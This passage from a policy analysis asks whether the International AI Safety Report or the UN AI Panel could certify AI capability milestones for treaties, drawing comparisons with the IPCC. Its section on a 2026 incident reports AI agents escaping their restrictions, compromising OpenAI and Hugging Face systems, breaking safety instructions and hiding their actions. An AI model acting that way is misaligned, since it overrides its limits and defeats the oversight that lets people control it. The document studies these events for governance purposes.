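The *International AI Safety Report* has more developed procedures than the UN Panel. The UK government's notice on the report, dated February 2024, accompanies a published set of principles and procedures. The report must explain where and why experts disagree. Contributors should work towards consensus, but the report can note dissenting views if differences remain, which a yes-or-no ruling would not allow.

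According to IISD, the governments' nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel shape the report's scope and review drafts. The writers have the final say over the text, so governments cannot veto a sentence. A nominee's review of a draft also does not by itself mean that the government accepts what the draft says.

The membership is a further difficulty. IISD's list of the countries represented on the advisory panel for the 2026 edition includes China but not the United States, where most frontier developers are based. A ruling that those companies had reached a milestone would therefore come from a process without an American nominee, run by a secretariat inside the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's staff know a lot about testing advanced models, though, which would be useful to a certifier.

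Future editions are not guaranteed either. The UK's notice, last updated in July 2025, refers to two publications, both now released, and contains no commitment to a third. Bengio and colleagues call the report a series, so another edition may well follow. A treaty whose trigger might not be met for years would need a firmer commitment to future editions.

### What would have to change

States could achieve part of what certification would do without amending a panel's founding text. A treaty can attach consequences to any public event, including the publication of a particular finding. For example, a dozen states could agree that their obligations will begin when the UN Panel reports with high confidence that AI does most of the research at frontier developers. The Panel would still only assess evidence, and the states' agreement would give its finding legal effect.

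However, the Panel would have no duty to address the question, and its answer might not match the treaty's wording. It would still lack the evidence. Its preliminary report also carries a disclaimer that the publication "does not affect the position of any State Member" on any multilateral agreement. If the Panel repeated this disclaimer in a report meant to trigger a treaty, any reluctant party would quote it.

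A dependable arrangement would require a new General Assembly decision giving the Panel an explicit task with a deadline, permission to examine evidence beyond existing research, some exception to the military limit, and regular funding that did not depend on donors. The Panel would also have to adopt rules on voting and recusal, which it could do immediately. The treaty parties would have to provide access to company records through their own laws, because the Assembly cannot compel companies to disclose them.

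The Panel ends its preliminary report by saying that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The sentence is about following up the Global Dialogue and does not mention certification, so it shows at most a general willingness. As the wording implies, Member States would have to assign the task. The review at the eighty-second session is the obvious occasion to do so, but the United States, which objected to the Panel in its current form, would be present.

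Turning the Safety Report into a certifier would depend less on amending existing terms than on creating new ones. The UK could quickly change the terms of its own commission, but it could not make other countries accept the result. They would have to agree on a founding text that named the certifier, defined the question it had to answer, guaranteed its future and moved its secretariat out of a single government's institute. The United States would have to agree too for the ruling to bind American companies. The result would be a new organisation, even if many of the same scientists worked for it.

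## What the two bodies have published on capabilities and incidents

The Safety Report and the UN Panel could have come close to certification in practice, whatever their founding texts allow. Both have stated without qualification that AI reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but other people defined that milestone and marked the answers. Neither has ruled on whether AI does most AI research, and no treaty gives them that task. The UN Panel's fairly quick finding on a serious incident, published in September 2026, is the best evidence so far of how the Panel might perform as a certifier, although the incident was easier to assess than a capability milestone would be.

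### The Safety Report, from o3 to the second edition

Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a chair's note before the report came out on 29 January 2025. He wrote that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, and that progress might therefore stay fast or even speed up. He also warned that there was no public information about how well o3 handled real, open-ended work. The note was prompt and sensible, but the results Bengio reported were OpenAI's own early ones.

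A certifier would have had to do more, as one of those tests shows. On a set of abstract puzzles, o3 scored 87.5% with an enormous amount of computing power and 75.7% with much less. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, offers its main prize for a score of 85% but also limits computing power, so neither result qualified. A certifier applying those rules would have had to say that AI had not passed the 85% mark, although a journalist could fairly have written that it had.

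The first edition discussed the automation of AI research mainly as one reason why forecasts differed. Experts expected anything from slow to extremely rapid progress, and AI that accelerated AI research was one way progress could become extremely rapid. It also reported that one company had raised its own rating of its leading model's biological and chemical risk from "low" to "medium".

Bengio's team issued two shorter Key Updates in autumn 2025, one on capabilities in October and one on safeguards and risk management in November, because the field could change within months or even weeks and editions were a year apart. The October update comes closest in the series to regular monitoring of capabilities, but it reviewed evidence that others had produced and set no threshold that later updates could use to judge whether a milestone had been crossed.

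Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second edition of the Safety Report, published in February 2026, to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the UN Panel's work. This made the report a better match for a capability milestone. A main finding was that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At a summit in India that month, Bengio said the rise of agents that work on their own for extended periods was a major change since the first edition, according to dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

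In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues mention AI research automation only in brackets. They thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example "if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself". The word "begin" suggests that they did not think this was happening yet. They illustrated the range with scenarios and forecasts based on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. A government can use this range for planning, but a certifier would have to determine which of the three outcomes had occurred.

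The second edition comes closest to a finding on a dangerous capability in its discussion of biological weapons. In 2025, several companies, each applying its own rule, released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The report's summary describes these decisions but does not say whether the models had the capability. A treaty drafter should distinguish "AI can help a novice" from "nobody can rule out that AI can help a novice", since the two might become true years apart.

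They were much more direct about mathematics, writing that leading systems had achieved gold-medal performance on Olympiad questions. The Olympiad's organisers set new problems every year, mark answers to a common standard and decide the score needed for a gold medal (35 out of 42 in 2025), which leaves little room for dispute. Even so, only Google DeepMind's result was officially marked, by the competition's coordinators, while OpenAI used former medallists. No comparable organisation sets and marks tests of AI research automation, so a treaty would have to create one.

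The second edition also has a disclaimer describing the report as a synthesis of existing research that does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. This is reasonable for a long document with more than 100 contributors, but it would be awkward in a ruling that stops companies from training models, because somebody has to be willing to sign such a ruling.

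### How old the evidence was on publication

The full reports of both bodies were partly out of date on the day they appeared.

| Publication | Latest evidence | Published | Already overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, first edition | 5 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | Capability findings, by the o3 results of 20 December (covered in a note) |
| Safety Report, second edition | Developments during 2025 | February 2026 | "At least 700 million" weekly AI users, when ChatGPT alone had passed 800 million in October |
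| UN Panel, preliminary report | Benchmark scores up to about May 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Warnings about agents based largely on laboratory tests, when OpenAI's agents had been breaking out of their restrictions since May |

The first edition was published 55 days after its cut-off, which is not long for a report of that size. The work before the cut-off takes longer. Bengio and colleagues list advisers for a planning phase from February to July 2025, so the second edition took about a year from the start of planning to release.

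The delay behind the last row is harder to remedy. The Panel's members could not have covered OpenAI's agents in July, even if they had written faster, because nobody outside the companies involved knew about the agents.

### The UN Panel's preliminary report

The Panel released its preliminary report less than five months after the General Assembly appointed its members. In the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called the report a foundation for a first comprehensive report in 2027. Bengio said in the same release that AI capabilities were outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt.

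The benchmark figures that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI collected support him. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The best models now correctly answer about 95% of the PhD-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, up from 36% in 2023, so that test can hardly distinguish between top models.

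The Panel also reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Either rate is fast, but the range is wide for a treaty, because task length would grow eightfold in a year at the faster rate and only about 3.3 times at the slower one. If a milestone required agents to handle tasks 32 times as long as today's, which is five doublings, the parties would not know whether to expect it in 20 months or in 35. A certifier could wait and measure task length, but governments would find it hard to prepare for the milestone.

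None of these figures shows how much AI research AI does, and the evidence on that question was thinner. The Panel cited RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but the agents' success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The Panel also cited steadily improving results in data science competitions. Because models had improved since the published tests, it called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This was fair, but a certifier with only a lower bound can confirm milestones below it and cannot tell whether higher ones have been reached.

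The Panel added that AI developers were reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code. The sentence does not identify the developers or the period. Anthropic's figure for May 2026 was above 80%. If a treaty had set a trigger at 80% of new code, the Panel's figure would have been below it and Anthropic's above it. Determining whether the trigger had been met would have required an agreed way of counting.

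The Panel's July outlook puts self-improving agents in the "long-term", after networks of cooperating agents and mature governance frameworks, and gives no years for these periods. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Self-improving agents would be a further step, but few readers of the outlook can have expected Anthropic's announcement so soon. The Panel also left AI research automation out of its examples of areas where the evidence is too weak for confident conclusions, and out of its planned briefs, whose subjects included child safety, the environment and financial markets.

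The Panel's most important finding for certification is that leading developers had begun to restrict the release of models that exceeded their own risk thresholds, but there was no standard evaluation and no external verification. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Assurance about AI depends largely on developers' goodwill, whereas medicines and aircraft go through rigorous independent assessment. The Panel described the institutions that could assess capabilities independently as "embryonic", but it did not propose to act as a certifier itself.

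Its longest example concerns cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic and its partners limited access to a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The Panel gave a fairly detailed account of the model's abilities, much of it from Anthropic's own reports, but did not say whether it would have restricted access at the same level of ability. Some of the evidence came from a user of such models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. A developer would find it harder to inflate such a figure than its own test scores. But when AI does research inside a laboratory, there is often no outside user to count the results.

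If a treaty required both bodies to agree before its obligations began, the safeguard would be weaker than it sounds, because two reports based on the same sources can easily share an error. The UN Panel cites the Safety Report for the Olympiad result, for developers' control of test data and for the evidence dilemma. The two bodies also share Bengio as a chair, and two UN Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report.

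### The evidence dilemma

The first edition of the Safety Report already described the evidence dilemma. It also described a partial answer, which is to have rules that trigger particular safeguards when new evidence of risk appears.

Bengio and colleagues warn both that acting early can entrench measures that do not work and that waiting can leave society exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts more weight on the danger of delay. It calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and recommends tests that are harder to game, better methods for examining the inside of models, and monitoring of AI systems after release. All three would improve the evidence, but would not establish how much evidence a certifier needs.

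How sure a certifier should be before ruling that AI has reached a milestone depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that AI has reached the milestone, *E* the loss from imposing the obligations when it has not, and *L* the loss from failing to impose them when it has. The certifier should say yes when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*E*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *E*/(*E* + *L*). That threshold is 20% if a late ruling would cause four times the loss of a false alarm, and 50% if the losses would be equal.

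The formula is crude, but it suggests how the treaty's parties and the experts could divide the work. The parties could settle the political question of how to weigh an unnecessary pause against a late one by writing the required probability into the treaty. The experts would then have to estimate only *p*. Such an estimate would be new for both bodies. The Safety Report's summary treats very different futures as plausible without ranking them, and the UN Panel has since declined to put a number on the severe risks that worry it most.

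### The Hugging Face incident and the Panel's brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations broke out of their restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page for its brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that no human directed the individual steps. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They also report that OpenAI missed several chances to notice, beginning in late May, when one of its own teams saw an agent doing something it should not have.

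The public learned of the incident from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that it had found and contained an autonomous AI agent in its systems, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. A week later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026), while executives elsewhere in the industry pressed for more details. On 26 August, OpenAI published the technical report and its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and an outside investigation came out the same day. The UN Panel's brief followed on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

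The brief therefore came 67 days after the first public disclosure and 26 days after the detailed evidence. For 41 of those 67 days, outsiders were mostly waiting for OpenAI and its reviewers. A faster Panel could have saved two or three weeks at most, but a legal duty on OpenAI to hand over its records might have saved more than a month.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). In it, Bengio says researchers had long warned that humans could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, was able to pursue that goal, and ran in an environment that did not prevent it. All three conditions had now been met outside the laboratory. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the Panel was more concerned that current training methods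 can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that humans could keep more capable agents under control.

The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It reviews practices in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that decision-makers might copy, but makes no recommendations. The Panel notes that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. This is a good argument for an international body that collects incident reports, whether or not it also certifies anything.

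### What each investigator could see

OpenAI had by far the best access because the agents had run on its own systems, and it decided what to publish. It was investigating itself, although it had said in July that external advisers were helping with the review and that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing it.

The outside reviewers had real but brief access. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Cotra and Wijk are METR staff, and Greenblatt, who works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. Pacifici (2026), in a post with the same title, quotes their statement that they worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. They also stated that OpenAI had made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those they noted. METR was in a worse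 position with Anthropic in October, when the company withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Jackson and Ford were nevertheless more alarmed by the limits of the OpenAI investigation than by the details it uncovered.

The UN Panel was one step further from the event. It says it drew on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research, and it mentions no logs, interviews or visits of its own. This was within its mandate because the published reports on a private event were something like existing research. Much of the Panel's diagnosis was already available in August from OpenAI, whose account had sections on misalignment in training and on gaps in its safeguards. The Panel added a comparison with other research, a discussion of what governments might do, and the authority of a body the General Assembly had appointed.

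The Panel could have corrected an important omission by OpenAI only if METR had caught it. The Panel also could not easily have checked METR's findings, because three people had seen the relevant material on site and the Panel's 40 members apparently had not. A certifier could rely on inspectors in this way if the treaty gave them a right of access and left the panel to interpret what they found. Here, access depended on OpenAI's agreement.

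### Could the same panel certify a capability?

The brief shows that the Panel has some useful abilities. It took up a subject that was not on its July list of planned briefs, agreed on a text within four weeks of the main evidence, and published an unwelcome finding about a leading American company. Fears that 40 experts from around the world would need years to say anything now look exaggerated.

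No one doubted, however, that the breach had happened. Hugging Face had detected it, OpenAI had admitted it, and outsiders had looked into it before the Panel published its brief. A capability milestone may have no victim to report it. If a company's AI had taken over most of its research, the company might be the only party that knew, and it would have a reason to keep quiet if announcing it meant stopping work. OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving for about seven weeks before another company's disclosure made the matter public. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own systems, the Panel might not have published a brief.

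The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also avoided saying whether the incident was a loss of control, even though it had a definition to apply. It counts control as lost when people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. One could argue that the incident fits because hundreds of agents did things that nobody wanted for weeks, or that it does not because people stopped the agents once they understood what was going on. In its press release and on its website, the Panel takes neither position and calls the incident a warning about one possible route to loss of control. That is a good answer for an assessment, but if a treaty's obligations began with a loss of control, the parties would still not know whether they were bound.

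A scale agreed in advance would have made a ruling easier. IST, a security and technology institute, describes one with warning levels from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms). If the parties to a treaty had adopted such a scale and attached an obligation to one of its levels, the Panel could have been asked just to place the incident on the scale. People would still have disputed the placement, but that is a much narrower question.

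Critics accepted that the intrusion happened but disputed the Panel's interpretation of it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the failure lay in the company's security and oversight. They object to passages in which the Panel treats the agents' written notes as signs of motive, such as the statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward. The Panel had said that it used words such as "goal" and "try" as shorthand for observable behaviour, without implying humanlike minds, but Tucker and colleagues think it did not stick to this.

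The same dispute could arise over a ruling on AI research automation, where wording that does little harm in a brief could become the main point of contention. If a clause depended on whether AI "chooses" which experiments to run, the certifier would have to decide whether a model's written plan counted as a choice or as the predictable result of a goal its developers had set. The drafters could avoid much of this by referring to observable facts, such as whether a human approved each experiment before it ran.

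Another difficulty is that the Panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updated versions at the same link. This is a sensible way to publish quickly, since the Panel can correct mistakes as better evidence arrives. But if a company suspends training because of the first version and the second reverses the finding, the company cannot recover the lost months. A treaty could address this by imposing light duties, such as reporting and a freeze on further scaling, after a provisional ruling and reserving heavier ones for a final version.

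The brief also had no automatic consequences, so nobody had much reason to obstruct it. OpenAI was already under public pressure to explain itself, and the Panel was not about to penalize it. In a dispute over a trigger, the developer's lawyers would examine every sentence before publication, and governments would probably take an interest too. The 26 days between the detailed evidence and the brief are therefore closer to a best case than a normal one.

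Even the best case might be too slow for some purposes. METR published its review of Anthropic's research-automation threshold on 5 November 2026. At the pace of the September brief, the Panel would have published its own finding on about 1 December, three weeks after Anthropic declared the threshold met. That delay would probably be tolerable for obligations meant to last for years. It would matter more for a rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research, because the wait would have ended before the Panel reported.

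As a low-stakes test, the Panel could choose one precisely worded milestone for AI research automation, state in advance what evidence would count, and publish a yes, a no or a probability in its next brief, with no obligations attached. Governments would then see whether the Panel's members could agree on an answer and how much developers were willing to show the Panel.

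## How the IPCC has influenced climate treaties

Governments have used the IPCC as an assessor since 1988, so its record is much longer than either AI panel's. It has helped keep climate change on the diplomatic agenda and has informed the temperature goal governments chose. It has also written the methods that treaties oblige countries to use when they count their emissions, which is the closest it comes to a binding role. No obligation in the climate convention of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 or the Paris Agreement of 2015 takes effect when the IPCC reaches a particular finding.

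### The 1990 report and the climate convention

In its first assessment report, published in 1990, the IPCC was certain that human activity was adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere and warming the Earth's surface, although it discussed many uncertainties. The report led to the climate convention, according to the doc.surf encyclopaedia article *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*.

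The dates are consistent with the IPCC's 1990 report having helped bring about the climate convention. In November 1990, ministers at the Second World Climate Conference adopted a declaration, and in December the UN General Assembly set up a secretariat for treaty talks. Negotiators agreed on a text in New York on 9 May 1992. But earlier events suggest a smaller role for the IPCC. In June 1988, before the IPCC first met, a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions. That December, the General Assembly passed a resolution on protecting the climate, which the convention's preamble recalls. Governments created the IPCC because climate change was already on their agenda. The 1990 report probably did less to start the talks than to give governments a common account of the science from which to negotiate. Haas would expect this when officials are unsure where their country's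 interests lie.

The United Nations (1992) *Framework Convention on Climate Change* aims, in Article 2, to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. The article does not define that level or name anyone to determine it. "Dangerous" is about as vague as "most AI research", and the drafters could have asked the IPCC to determine the level. The convention names the IPCC only in Article 21, on interim arrangements, under which the head of the temporary secretariat is to cooperate closely with the panel on scientific advice.

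The vagueness did little immediate harm because no duty depended on a ruling that the climate had become dangerous. Countries had to prepare emissions inventories and report on their policies regardless. Under Article 3, they also should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage, which is one answer to the evidence dilemma.

### The 1995 report and the Kyoto Protocol

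Article 4 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change required the parties, at their first conference, to review whether the richer countries' commitments were adequate, using the best available scientific information, and then to take "appropriate action". With a scheduled review like this, governments know the date in advance but can choose their response, whereas a trigger commits them in advance to a particular response whenever its condition is met.

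The first conference met in Berlin in spring 1995 and adopted the Berlin Mandate, which launched the talks that produced the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997. The IPCC did not complete its second assessment report until December 1995, so the report cannot have caused the decision to negotiate. But it may well have strengthened the case for a firm result, since in it the IPCC concluded for the first time that the evidence pointed to a discernible human influence on the climate.

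The United Nations (1997) *Kyoto Protocol* required the richer countries to bring their combined emissions at least 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. The IPCC could tell governments how emissions affect the climate, but not how to divide the cuts among themselves, and the individual targets look like the product of bargaining. The United States negotiated a cut of 7% but never ratified the treaty, while Australia could increase its emissions by 8% and Iceland by 10%. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had already fallen far below that after Soviet industry collapsed.

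### Methods that the treaties make obligatory

Governments can't measure the gas from every cow and exhaust pipe, so they have to estimate emissions. In the simplest case, they multiply an amount of activity, such as the number of cattle, by an emission factor, such as the methane that an average animal produces in a year. Different factors give different totals, so countries with binding targets need common methods. Article 5 of the Kyoto Protocol requires methods that the IPCC has accepted and the parties have agreed on. If a country uses other methods, the protocol provides for adjustments to its figures.

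Article 5 applies the same double approval to global warming potentials. A gas's global warming potential compares the warming effect of one tonne of it, over a chosen period, with that of one tonne of carbon dioxide. UNFCCC's *Common metrics*, a web page from the convention's secretariat, likens these numbers to exchange rates, because they convert every gas into a common unit:

carbon dioxide equivalent = tonnes of gas × global warming potential

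For the first Kyoto period, the parties used the values in the IPCC's second report, which rated methane's warming effect over 100 years at 21 times that of the same mass of carbon dioxide. In the fourth report, published in 2007, the figure was 25. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 million tonnes of methane in 1990, then later cut its methane by a quarter, to 1.5 million tonnes, and changed nothing else.

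| Million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | Methane counts as 21 | Methane counts as 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, both years | 100 | 100 |
| Methane in 1990 (2 million tonnes) | 42 | 50 |
| Methane after the cut (1.5 million tonnes) | 31.5 | 37.5 |
| Total in 1990 | 142 | 150 |
| Total after the cut | 131.5 | 137.5 |
| Reduction | 7.4% | 8.3% |

If the country had promised an 8% cut, as most of western Europe did at Kyoto, it would miss its target under the older value and meet it under the newer one, with the same cattle in both cases. A number from an IPCC report can therefore determine whether a state has complied with a treaty.

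The drafters limited this power in Article 5, which applies a revised value only to commitments for periods that the parties adopt after the revision. Countries therefore kept using 21 for methane until the end of 2012. In 2011 the parties agreed to use the fourth report's values for the protocol's second period. The fifth report, from 2013, puts methane at 28, and the parties later required countries to use its values in their reports under the convention by the end of 2024, 11 years after it came out.

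The parties also made choices that physics does not determine. Methane traps a lot of heat but mostly breaks down within a couple of decades, so its warming potential depends heavily on the period used. In the fifth report it is 28 over 100 years and 84 over 20 years. By choosing 100 years, the parties made a tonne of methane count for a third as much as it would have over 20. They also left out the report's separate, slightly higher value for methane from fossil fuels. The UNFCCC notes that the convention's scientific advisory body has acknowledged that warming potentials "were not designed with a particular policy goal in mind".

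Article 13 of the Paris Agreement still requires countries to prepare their inventories using methods that the IPCC has accepted and the parties have agreed on. The UNFCCC transparency rules of 2018 require each party to use the 100-year global warming potentials from the IPCC's fifth assessment report, or later values that the parties adopt. A country may leave out a source as insignificant only if it probably emits less than 0.05% of the national total or 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, whichever is lower. A country that lacks the resources for a more demanding method may use a simpler one but must document why.

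An AI treaty could copy this part of the IPCC's record fairly directly. One of the AI panels could write a method for calculating AI's share of research, the parties could adopt it, and inspectors could apply it to company records. The method would need weights for writing code, running experiments and choosing questions, as a greenhouse gas inventory needs weights for methane and carbon dioxide. A minimum company size would stop a five-person start-up from triggering anything. The UN Panel might need a wider mandate for this, because its founding resolution covers only the analysis of existing research. Still, governments would probably be more willing to let a panel write the method than rule on the result.

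However, freezing the method would be harder for AI than for climate policy. Methane's properties do not change, and the value of 21 remained in use for 17 years. AI tests become outdated much faster. A treaty that had fixed the science test GPQA Diamond as its measure in 2023 would now rely on a test that the best models have almost mastered.

### The Structured Expert Dialogue and the Paris temperature goal

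The 2 °C limit came from governments. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, heads of government agreed that warming should stay below 2 °C and that a later review would consider 1.5 °C, which small island states and the least developed countries thought essential for their survival. Governments formalised this in Cancún the following year, as Climate Analytics' *Briefing note on the report on the Structured Expert Dialogue* (2015) recounts. They cited the IPCC's fourth report as evidence that the world needed deep cuts in emissions.

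To support the review, the parties set up the Structured Expert Dialogue, in which government delegates questioned scientists face to face. According to the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), 53 experts made 60 presentations between June 2013 and February 2015, and delegates asked about 260 questions and received more than 330 answers. Most of the experts came from the IPCC, which was publishing its fifth assessment report over the same period.

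Because the evidence on 1.5 °C was thin, the IPCC's experts improvised with a scale on which one unit meant a move from one level of risk to the next, such as from "very low" to "low". Going from 1.5 °C to 2 °C of warming added an average of half a unit to each key risk. Delegates could weigh that difference against the cost of faster emissions cuts, but it would have been of little use to a certifier who had to say whether 2 °C was "dangerous".

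The two facilitators of the dialogue then went further than the scientists and concluded that governments should stop treating 2 °C as a "guardrail" up to which everyone would be safe and treat it as a "defence line" instead. They admitted that the science on 1.5 °C was less robust, but suggested that, as a precaution, governments might aim as far below 2 °C as possible. This was a judgment about how much risk to accept, which the IPCC left to others.

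Governments disagreed about what to do with the report. At talks in Bonn in June 2015, some countries warned against picking and choosing from the findings, according to Chiew's *2013-2015 review*. Climate Action Network, a campaign group, says in *Remember the Science* (2015) that Saudi Arabia and others also blocked an agreement to pass the conclusions to the group negotiating the Paris text.

In December 2015 the parties nevertheless adopted a goal of holding warming to "well below 2 °C" and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. The goal is in Article 2 of the Paris Agreement, which the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016) reproduces. The facilitators had written of "keeping warming well below 2 °C" seven months earlier. The similar wording suggests that the dialogue influenced the goal, but island states had been pressing for 1.5 °C since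 at least 2009 and would have done so in Paris without it. The scientists probably helped them most by making it harder to argue that 2 °C was safe.

### The report that governments requested and would not welcome

When the parties adopted the Paris Agreement, they noted that national pledges would lead to annual emissions of 55 billion tonnes in 2030, while a path to 2 °C required 40 billion. They gave no figure for 1.5 °C, and left it to be identified in a special report that they invited the IPCC to provide in 2018. Governments rarely leave a gap in their own decision for a panel to fill, but the IPCC's answer did not require any country to act differently.

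The IPCC released its report on 1.5 °C of warming in October 2018. According to Rappler's summary, carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by nearly half within 12 years to limit warming to that level. Before the release, governments reviewed the report's Summary for Policymakers line by line at a meeting in South Korea, where the United States and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections to it.

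Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, delegates argued for two and a half hours over whether to "welcome" the report or "note" it. Many countries, including small island states and the Europeans, wanted to welcome it and pointed out that governments had commissioned it. Saudi Arabia, the United States, Kuwait and Russia were willing only to note it, according to Asia Pacific Report's *Nations close ranks to stop big four oil producers* (2018). A State Department spokesman said that welcoming the report "would denote endorsement", as quoted in Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*. An American delegate told the conference that approving the summary in October had not implied endorsement of its findings either. The conference eventually welcomed the report's timely completion.

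This is discouraging for anyone who wants a panel to certify milestones. The four governments had helped request the report and approve its summary, yet they still claimed the right not to accept it, even though accepting it would have had no direct consequences for them. The episode could also support automatic triggers. If obligations had followed from publication itself, four delegations could not have delayed them by objecting to a word in Katowice. But those governments would presumably have fought much harder over the text in South Korea, or refused to join the treaty.

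### What makes an obligation begin

In all three treaties, obligations begin with ratifications, dates and deadlines.

| Treaty | Entry into force | Later duties |
|---|---|---|
| Climate convention (1992) | 90 days after the 50th ratification | Fixed deadlines, such as a first report within six months for richer countries |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 90 days after ratification by 55 parties, including richer countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Emission limits for a fixed period, 2008 to 2012 |
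| Paris Agreement (2015) | 30 days after ratification by 55 parties with at least 55% of global emissions | New national plans and a joint stocktake, each every five years |

Kyoto's 55% rule is a numerical trigger, but applying it took no scientific judgment because the drafters had fixed the data in advance. They defined 1990 emissions as the amounts that governments had reported by the day the protocol was adopted, so the UN Secretary-General, who holds the ratifications, only had to add up the emissions of the countries that had ratified. The protocol did not enter into force until February 2005, because the United States stayed out and the others could not reach 55% without Russia. An AI treaty could use similar arithmetic to make sure that it began only when the main AI powers had joined, but this would not establish whether AI had reached a milestone.

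The global stocktake is the closest thing to a trigger based on science. Under Article 14 of the Paris Agreement, the parties assess their collective progress in the light of the best available science, starting in 2023. Even if they are far off course, as they were that year, the agreement does not require further cuts. The outcome must "inform" countries when they revise their plans "in a nationally determined manner". At the end of the first stocktake, in Dubai, the parties recognised the IPCC's estimate that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require a 43% cut in global emissions between 2019 and 2030, but each country remained free to decide how much of that cut to make.

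The Kyoto negotiators assigned checking and certification to bodies other than the IPCC. Teams of experts, mostly government nominees, review each country's emissions report and identify possible problems, and the meeting of the parties decides what to do about them. Article 12 let richer countries earn credits from projects that cut emissions in poorer ones. "Operational entities" designated by the parties, in practice mostly auditing firms, certified those cuts. They had to decide whether a reduction was real and whether it would have happened without the project, and money depended on their decisions. A certifier of AI milestones might resemble these auditors more than the IPCC. But it should not be paid the same way, because the project developers who wanted the credits usually hired and paid the auditors.

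### Whether governments would have acted without the IPCC

Much of the evidence that the IPCC influenced climate treaties is that the treaties followed its reports. This evidence is weak because the same governments commission the reports and negotiate the treaties, so their concern about the climate could explain both.

Governments would probably have agreed on some kind of climate convention in the 1990s even without the IPCC, given how much happened in 1988. But each government might have relied on its own scientists and had reason to distrust everyone else's. Cash and colleagues' work suggests that a joint assessment would reduce this distrust, while the Kyoto targets fit Haas's view that experts cannot override power.

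The IPCC's influence is easiest to establish for inventory methods and warming potentials, where the treaties name the IPCC and require parties to use its work. But if the IPCC had not existed, the parties would have had to find someone else to do this work, because the 1992 convention already required comparable methods.

Broad agreement on the science has not brought emissions down. The facilitators of the Structured Expert Dialogue reported in 2015 that the world was off track and that the emission rate was accelerating. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. The treaty texts help explain this. Kyoto limited only the richer countries' emissions, and Article 10 ruled out new commitments for the rest, where emissions were growing fastest. Any country could leave Kyoto after three years by giving a year's notice, and binding penalties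 would have required an amendment. The Paris Agreement covers nearly everyone, but countries set their own targets, and the committee that promotes compliance must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

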